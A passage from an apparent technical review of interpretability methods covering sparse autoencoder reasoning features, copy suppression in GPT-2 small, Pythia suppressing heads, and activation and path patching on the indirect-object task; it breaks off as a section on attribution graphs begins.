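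One known cause of such gaps is absorption, in which a feature for mathematics stops firing on algebra because a narrower feature for algebra fires instead. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew wider. The 6% may be too low for features in general, because the study left out rare features and those that stopped firing when their passages were shortened, which together made up 79% of features in the widest autoencoders.

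### Features for reasoning

"Colorado" is easy to test because people mostly agree on which texts mention it. Reasoning is harder, partly because written reasoning has a style of its own, full of phrases like "first", "wait" and "I need to". A feature that responds only to those phrases would still separate reasoning from other text. George Ma and colleagues looked for this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

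- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning.
- It stays stable when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

The researchers chose candidate features by comparing reasoning text with ordinary text from the Pile. The reasoning text was either written-out solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning included. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took up to 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ between the two sets of text. They had 22 configurations across six models, including two reruns with other ranking measures.

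They then tested whether a few words were enough to activate these features. For each feature, they found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts and inserted some into ordinary 64-token passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting a three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature using the method that had the largest effect on it.

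| Class | Cohen's $d$ from injection | Significance | Share of candidates in the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | | 10–55% |

In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. Taking the best of eight methods raises these numbers, but chance alone would put fewer than 1% of features above the $d$ threshold of 0.2, which is more than three standard errors from zero with 500 passages on each side.

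The size of the effect varied a lot by model. In the two Gemma 2 models, injection had a large effect on only 1 to 8% of candidates. In the larger Gemma 3 model, injected tokens raised the average activation from a baseline of 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text, but the median reached only 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. For many features, the injected tokens reproduced only part of the response to real reasoning.

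Ma and colleagues used a different test for features in the context-dependent class. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote false positives and false negatives to test the guess. For false positives, it wrote non-reasoning texts that fit its guess, which counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts. For false negatives, it paraphrased reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature, and a paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. Gemini wrote five of each per round and stopped after ten rounds, or once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind.

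One feature fired on a passage that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and worked out how many stickers Jane has left. It did not fire on Gemini's paraphrase, which did the same subtraction without using the first person or announcing a plan. It did fire on a text about someone who "comprehensively" stocked a break room with coffee and then "thoroughly" tidied the cables. Based on these results, Gemini described the feature as detecting "I" together with adverbs like these and words such as "first" and "next". In the main configurations, Gemini examined 248 features and classified none as genuine reasoning features.

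The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect this from sparse autoencoders. It models the activation on a reasoning text as $h = a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait" and $g$ is random variation with a typical length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The autoencoder pays a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of feature activation. Even if it has a perfect feature for every direction, the penalty shrinks the cue only from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$, while it wipes out most of the small components of $g$. The expected squared length of what remains of $bg$ is at most

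$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue keeps three quarters of its length. If the variation covers 16 directions, it keeps at most 48% of its squared length, and if it covers 100, it keeps at most 1.4%. The argument assumes that the non-cue part of reasoning is spread evenly over many directions, which may or may not be true of real models.

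### How much the reasoning result refutes

None of the 248 features passed, but the test was very strict. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a feature fires on all reasoning and nothing else, and Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. A feature with 95% precision and 95% recall on ordinary text could easily fail. Tian and colleagues' generated texts were further examples of a feature's concept, so the share that failed to activate the feature estimates how often it misses the concept. Gemini wrote its texts to defeat the feature, so its successes show that counterexamples exist but not how common they are.

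Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one "non-reasoning" text, a narrator works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases remove the reasoning along with the style, so a reasoning feature should stop firing on them. For example, one reduces a passage that plans how to analyse ethical concerns about AI to a statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. Gemini also made the final classification, using evidence that it had largely produced.

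Another problem is that a cue can be part of how a model reasons. If a model writes "Wait" and then rechecks its last step, a feature for "Wait" could help trigger the recheck but would still fail the second criterion. Ma and colleagues accept that wording and reasoning are often coupled. To find out whether the model relies on such a feature, one would have to remove it and see whether the answers get worse.

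Their one intervention instead amplified three features, one at a time, in the larger Gemma 3 model. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates the effect of two of the features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one and to 20.2% with the other. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the amplification may have left the model unable to give a usable answer. These two features clearly affect the output, but the experiment can't show whether they help with reasoning.

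In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features from the mathematics dataset were also among the top 100 from the general questions. Features for reasoning itself should have appeared in both lists. This comparison may be the strongest support for the paper's conclusion, and it doesn't rely on counterexamples. Contrasting reasoning with ordinary text probably finds mostly features tied to the wording or subject of a particular dataset. The paper acknowledges that models could still represent reasoning in some other way, such as across many features at once.

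### Copy suppression in ordinary text

Counterexamples written to test a claim can refute it, but they don't measure how much of a component's normal behaviour the claim covers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measured this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the IOI circuit's two negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" proposes that head 10.7 does the same thing on all kinds of text: when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, it lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head lowers the logit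 of "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. The head seemed to work against the IOI task because this general correction is unhelpful there.

The claim would be false if the head attended to tokens that earlier layers had not predicted, or if it attended to a token without suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues first checked both possibilities from the weights, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model is predicting the token, the head's query matches that token better than any other. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so a head that merely matched identical tokens might pass this second check. The researchers therefore repeated the check with the token present at the current position instead of predicted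 there, and the match was much weaker.

They took ordinary text from OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text, and the head attended to that token and lowered its logit.

Their main result comes from an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and from each of those it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They compared the model's predictions under this ablation with its normal predictions, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and did the same after mean-ablating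 the head's whole direct contribution to the output:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where ablating the head made the most difference.

The 76.9% is impressive for a single account of a head across the whole training distribution, but it depends on how the effect is measured. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss, but 45% when the measure is the absolute change in loss on each prediction. The absolute measure doesn't let gains and losses cancel, which matters because the head harms almost as many predictions as it helps. The same kind of ablation also preserves more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though none as much as 10.7, so part of the 76.9% is not specific to copy suppression.

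The ablation leaves the head's own attention weights in place. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, and this recovered just 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token raised the figure to 61%. The head's queries therefore depend on something besides the prediction itself, but the researchers do not know what it is. They also can't say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

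Many of the tokens that the head fails to suppress are function words such as "of", "that" and "their". The head also often suppresses a related word more than the word it attends to. When it attends to "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" the most. A test that counted only exact repeats would record these related-word cases as failures, but McDougall and colleagues suggest widening the claim to cover them.

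Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated the name movers. With no name mover predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop lowering its score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

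A similar-looking head in another model may work differently. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a suppressing head in a small model trained to sort lists, but this head runs in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output. It attends to the same tokens and lowers their logits without responding to an earlier prediction, so testing only its attention and output would not reveal the difference.

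### Suppressing heads during training

A claim about a component can also be true of a finished model but false of the same model earlier in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced suppressing heads through Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Early on, these models do worse than chance on IOI. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter version preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts, although its predictions on general text were improving over the same period.

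By that point some heads were copying the repeated name into the output. To check that this copying was harmful, Dahiya and Blondin replaced those heads' outputs with averages over prompts in which no name repeats. The logit difference improved in all three model sizes they studied closely. When they changed only what the heads read at the first "John", the heads promoted the substituted name instead. This is good evidence that the heads copy the name itself and don't just respond to repetition.

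The head that counteracts this copying developed later. In the finished 160-million-parameter model it is head 8.9, chosen because ablating it hurt the logit difference more than ablating any other head. At step 2,000, the head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention from the last token. That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. The head's direct effect on the score for "John" grew from almost nothing to a large reduction. This helps with the IOI task because "John" is the wrong answer, unlike the effect of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the score for the right answer.

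To test whether the change in this head mattered, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and accuracy rose to 69%. Across the three model sizes, copying the weights closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the finished model. In the finished models, ablating the suppressing head left accuracy between 78% and 99%, so other components must also keep the model from answering "John".

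## Patching between prompts that differ in one respect

Ablating a head can show that a model needs it, but not what information the head supplies. Activation patching can show this, because the researcher chooses which information to change. If two prompts differ only in who gives a drink, any effect of patching between them must come from information about who gives it.

Like any test with contrast prompts, patching misses components that behave the same on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that make the model answer with a country. To find those, a researcher would need a second prompt whose correct answer is not a country.

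### Choosing the pair

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. Patching copies the output at, for example, position 10 of one run into position 10 of another, so one extra token near the start would misalign every later word. Names can easily cause this problem. In *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for patching, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens and that each model splits text differently. A pair of prompts that aligns in one model may therefore not align in another.

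The two competing answers should also be single tokens, so that the researcher can compare their scores at one position. The model has to show the behaviour on the clean prompt, or patching has nothing to break or restore.

There are still many ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. The table shows four. In each case the original prompt, whose right answer is "Mary", is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

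| Change | Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names' roles | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name repeats, and where it first stood |
| Use three unrelated names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |
| Move S1 | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Where the repeated name first stood |
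| Change the repeated name but keep its position | When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | Mary | Which name repeats |

Swapping the roles of the two names reverses the model's preference, but it can't show whether a component carries the name "John" or that the repeated name came second. Using three unrelated names removes everything the model needs for the task, so it is good for finding all the components involved but doesn't show what any of them carries.

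Patching between these prompts can be informative even for the last two changes, which leave the right answer as "Mary". Suppose a head's output records that the repeated name came second. If a researcher replaces that output with the head's output from the prompt where S1 has moved, later heads receive the wrong position and may pick the wrong name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for working out what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit.

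The choice of corrupted token strongly affects which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in 500 prompts and patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Using logit difference as the metric, they detected seven of the 13 heads in the main classes of the IOI circuit, including only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three name movers. They suggest that changing the first two names reveals where the model processes the names themselves, while changing the second "John" reveals where it works out which name is the indirect object.

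Han-yu Wang (2026) uses explicit rules for choosing pairs in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. The study adapts the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Its prompts give a familiar word a temporary meaning. In one, Wang tells the model that in this game "small" means "big", then asks for a synonym of "small". Under this definition, the answer should be "big", but the word's usual meaning favours "tiny". The clean prompt is the same except that a word with little meaning of its own, such as "item", replaces "small" in both places. The candidate answers, "big" and "tiny", are the same in both prompts.

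An item was eligible for patching in a given model only if it met three conditions:

- The familiar word and both candidate answers were single tokens in that model.
- The clean and corrupted prompts had the same number of tokens.
- The model preferred the defined answer more strongly on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one.

The study used 32 items from a pool of 80 pairs of opposites in each of four models, but only 14 in a fifth, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The third condition ensures there is a loss for patching to recover, but it also limits the results to items on which the familiar meaning interferes.

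### Three runs and a normalised effect

A typical patching experiment has three runs. The researcher first runs the clean prompt and saves the component's output, then runs the corrupted prompt, and finally runs the corrupted prompt again with the saved output in place of the component's own. They score all three runs using the same two names, so that a positive logit difference always means a preference for "Mary". The normalised effect is

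$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and 1.4 in the patched run. The effect is (1.4 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.70, so patching this component moved the logit difference 70% of the way back to its clean value. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value completely. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1.

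The formula doesn't work for pairs that keep the same answer, such as those that only move S1, because the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal and the denominator is close to zero. For these pairs, researchers report the logit difference instead. In large models, a separate run for every component takes too long, so researchers can first narrow the search with gradient approximations to patching.

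A high normalised effect can have a trivial explanation. In the Stroop-style study, Wang patched the residual stream at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word's later appearance in the question. The average effects were 0.92 to 1.06 in the five models. But two of these positions are where the prompts contain different words. Patching them near the first layer is almost the same as replacing those words with the clean ones, so it would restore the answer even if the positions had no special role in later layers.

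The third position is more informative, because it holds "big" in both prompts. Patching it along with the other two raised the effect by 0.11 to 0.36. When the activation at this position came from another item's clean prompt, the effect fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and the average was below zero in all five models. However, the other items usually had a different defined answer, so this control may show only that the activation has to represent "big", and not that it also has to link "big" to the word being defined.

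### Noising and denoising

Researchers can put clean outputs into a corrupted run, which is called denoising, to test whether those outputs are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted outputs into a clean run and tests whether the clean outputs are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric and explain why with two small circuits in which components A and B both feed into C.

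| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| C needs only one of them (OR) | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

Denoising A doesn't help in the AND circuit because B is still corrupted, and noising A does no harm in the OR circuit because B is still clean. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role. If the model needs two halves of some information and a clean activation holds only one, patching it into the corrupted run will leave the output unchanged. Lincroft and colleagues write that the relevant information must be elsewhere when the output doesn't change, which doesn't account for this case.

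A successful patch can also overstate a component's role. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score for "Prize". If both words in the corrupted prompt are random, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The neuron's clean output already depends on what the head copied, so the researcher might miss the head, whereas noising would find both components.

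Neither direction shows how the effects of two components combine. If patching a name mover changes the logit difference by 0.5, a researcher may want to know whether it would still do so after a change to an S-inhibition head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the researcher forces the first head's output to $u$ and the second's to $v$, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. Then

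$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

is zero if the two effects simply add up. In the AND and OR circuits they do not. If $Y$ is 1 when the behaviour survives and 0 when it breaks, noising A and B gives $T = 0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$ for AND and $T = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$ for OR.

Patching one head at a time can miss many of these interactions. Kadu and colleagues quantify this in an idealised case where each head's output is a single number that is a linear function of earlier outputs, and the logit difference is a cubic polynomial in these numbers. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, but patching one head at a time gives only 7 independent constraints on them. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints.

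They then measured $T$ in GPT-2 small for 12 pairs of S-inhibition and name mover heads. In a typical run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by an average of only 2.62% of its usual size across the tested states, although the largest deviation was about 17%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all eight templates. Its comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise.

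The two effects are therefore nearly additive in the IOI circuit. However, the test holds the name mover's output fixed, so it doesn't cover the S-inhibition heads' main proposed role, which is to change what the name movers output by changing where they attend.

### Path patching

Patching a head affects every component that comes after it. If head A matters, it may act on the output directly or through head B. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish a case where B passes on A's information from one where A writes to the output itself and B strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching separates these cases by letting a change in one head reach only a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or another head's queries, keys or values.

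Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace the IOI circuit. For each head they tested, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a matching prompt with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every attention head fixed at its saved output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the other prompt.
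3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's value and letting everything after it respond normally.

They averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The MLP blocks are recomputed in the second step, so a "direct" path may pass through MLP blocks but not through other attention heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output. Patching the path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the final residual stream caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching the path from 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large increase. The paper called the first three heads name movers and the other two negative name movers.

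Next, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that make the name movers attend to "Mary". The name movers seemed to copy whatever they attended to, so their values needed no further explanation. Their keys at "Mary" could not reflect the repetition of "John", because the second "John" comes later in the prompt. That left their queries at the last token. With these queries as the receiver, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues therefore called these four S-inhibition heads.

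Two more rounds of patching completed the chain. When the receiver was the S-inhibition heads' values, the important heads were two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. When the receiver was the induction heads' keys at "went", the important heads were the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11. At each step, Wang and colleagues asked about one kind of input to one class of heads, which helps explain why they found heads that Zhang and Nanda's simpler search missed.

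A faster way to estimate a component's direct effect, which requires no patched runs, is to calculate how much its output adds to the final score. But the results may not match what happens when a researcher changes the component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared calculated contributions with the effects of changing components in two reward models, which score answers and are used to train language models. Across about 695 pairs of better and worse answers per model, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. These figures may not apply to IOI, partly because two answers to the same question usually differ in many respects, but they are a good reason to check calculated contributions by patching.

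### The token signal and the position signal

Path patching showed which heads affect the name movers, but not what information those heads send. Wang and colleagues thought that the S-inhibition heads might send two signals. A token signal would steer the name movers away from the name "John", and a position signal would steer them away from the position where the repeated name first appeared. Both signals favour "Mary" in ordinary IOI prompts, so the researchers built prompts that separate them.

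They combined three changes to the original prompt. Moving S1 reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. Replacing both names with random ones, keeping the same pattern of repetition, makes the token signal irrelevant but leaves the position signal unchanged. Swapping the names' roles reverses both signals. These changes produce six combinations, counting the original. For each combination, they ran the original prompt with the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads replaced by those from the altered prompt, and measured the logit difference.

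| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing the token signal alone cut the preference for "Mary" in half. Wang and colleagues summarised the results as

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

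where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The formula's average error is about 0.28, and all six measured values lie above its predictions. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the average error to about 0.1. The two signals therefore combine almost additively, with the position signal more than twice as strong. A pair that only swapped the names' roles would have shown the total effect but not how it divides.

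Wang and colleagues also traced the position signal to its source by replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with those from prompts where the position signal had changed. This produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8%. These earlier heads therefore supply the position signal but little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the token signal from the second "John", since they attend to it.

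The position information appears to be relative. When the researchers patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the name, the logit difference barely changed (3.57, compared with 3.56). They could not say exactly how the heads encode this information.

### Swap graphs

To design those experiments, Wang and colleagues had to guess that name and position were the properties to vary. A swap graph requires less guesswork. The researcher takes a set of prompts, patches a component's output between every pair, and measures how much each swap changes the model's prediction. Each prompt is a point on the graph, and two prompts are strongly linked if swapping the component's output between them has little effect. The researcher then looks for clusters and asks what the prompts in each one have in common.

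For head 9.9, the clusters mostly match the indirect object, as one would expect from a name mover. Its output can be swapped between two prompts whose right answer is "Mary", but not between a "Mary" prompt and an "Anna" prompt. Some prompts in which the object is a bone don't fit the clusters, which suggests that the head or the model treats them differently. Swap graphs also revealed heads that encode the gender of the subject's name, which the task does not require and a researcher might not have thought to test.

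The method requires many patched runs, almost 10,000 per component for a set of 100 prompts. The clusters can also mislead, because two outputs may be interchangeable without carrying the same information. Suppose a component stores the sum of two numbers and the model outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. Replacing a stored 4 with a 10 would not change the model's answer, so in the graph the component would appear to store only whether the sum is odd or even. Measuring the model's full range of predictions makes such coincidences less likely. Researchers can then test the suggested role with prompts that differ only in the property the component appears to store.

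### Backup heads

The name movers and their backup heads form an OR circuit, so ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that backup heads usually hide only part of a component's effect. They cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that backups make up for about 70% of what a component contributed, leaving about 30% to detect. The IOI result shows that compensation can be much more complete, at least when researchers remove a whole class of heads.

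Path patching to the output avoids the problem by holding the other heads at their normal outputs, so backup heads can't respond to the change. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way. To find the backup heads, they ablated the name movers and repeated the search. They kept the eight heads with effects above 2% that were not already in another class, a cutoff they call arbitrary. They suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

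Backup behaviour makes it hard to say what belongs in a circuit. The backup heads contribute little when the model runs normally, but anyone who left them out of the circuit would wrongly predict what happens when the name movers fail.

### Noise instead of a matched prompt

Matched prompts are not always easy to write, so some researchers corrupt the clean prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its important words, as an influential early study of how GPT models recall facts did. Zhang and Nanda compared this method to swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

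In IOI, noise removed the information about who gave the drink, but it also seems to have damaged other information that the name movers depend on. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object, "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers still behaved normally and attended to the first "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the attention split between the two names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs gave a normalised effect of 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise.

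Noise can also reverse the apparent role of a head. Head 0.10 helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first. Under noise, it appeared to hurt performance as measured by probability or KL divergence. Because the head is in the first layer, it reads the noisy vectors directly, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared.

The choice between noise and matched prompts also affects larger conclusions. Patching GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks using noise suggested that fact recall was concentrated around layer 16, but the peak was two to five times lower with matched prompts. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are wrong, and matched prompts gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. They recommend matched prompts where possible because the model processes them as ordinary text, and noise only when no suitable replacement lines up with the original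 prompt.

### The choice of metric

How important a patch looks can depend on the measure used. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can hide components that work against the right answer. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected because the threshold for a negative effect was −0.027. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detected using probability. Both were detected using logit difference, because it has no lower limit.

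The change in probability also depends on the starting probability, so the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy doesn't reflect any change too small to switch the answer, so the component that switches it gets all the credit.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most, but they warn that it can make damage to the model look like a partial recovery. Suppose the corrupted run strongly prefers "John", with a logit difference of −3.5, and the clean run strongly prefers "Mary", with one of 3.5. A patch that destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the logit difference to 0, for a normalised effect of 0.50, even though it would have restored nothing.

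The best protection against misjudging a patch is to look at the two logits separately. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Wang tested, the successful patch lowered the familiar answer's logit by 3.7 and left the defined answer's almost unchanged. A failed patch, which took one activation from another item, lowered the familiar answer's logit by 6.0 but also lowered the defined answer's by 8.0. Someone who measured only the familiar answer's logit would have thought the failed patch was better.

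### Patching a single direction

A component's output often carries several pieces of information, so researchers may want to patch only the part that represents one of them. If that part is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, and a component's activations are $\mathbf{a}$ on the prompt they are running and $\mathbf{a}'$ on the other prompt, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a} + (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{v}$$

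Patching along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ replaces the activation's component in that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A common way to find $\mathbf{v}$ is to search for the direction that changes the model's answer most reliably when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can find a direction that the model does not normally use.

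They explain this with a tiny network that outputs the number it receives. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, but here the third unit has not changed. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to make the second unit nonzero.

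Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They patched between IOI prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names and measured the percentage drop in logit difference. A 100% drop means that the model no longer prefers either name, and a 200% drop means that its preference has completely reversed. They searched for a direction in the MLP block of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little.

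| What they patched | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% |
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it reduced the logit difference by nearly half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the block's output. That part should make no difference, so this strongly suggests that the patch created an effect that does not exist in normal runs. The patch also pushed the MLP block's output well outside its usual range.

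The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% after the corresponding correction. A different method, based on what shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, found a direction with an effect of 111.5%. These results are evidence for the position signal that Wang and colleagues had identified by patching whole heads. In their experiment, reversing that signal lowered the logit difference by 128%, from 3.55 to −0.99.

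Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network illustrates the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden units can make the supposedly false direction the real one, and vice versa. They argue that such a rotation would not work in their language model examples because it would mix the activations of separate components.

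Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger against the word "illusion" than against the IOI result. Patching the MLP direction still does not show that the block normally carries the position signal, because patching the whole block has almost no effect. A researcher who finds a promising direction can compare it with a patch of the whole block in one extra run. Nadaf's library also flags patched activations that fall far outside the range seen in normal runs. A large effect from such an activation may come from behaviour that the patch created.

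## Testing the labels of features in an attribution graph

A researcher who patches activations must first decide which component or direction to change. An attribution graph helps with that choice. It maps the learned features that contributed to one answer to one prompt, and how those features affected one another. Someone then has to label the features, and the labels need testing.

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph to look for the intermediate step.

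### From a prompt to a labelled graph

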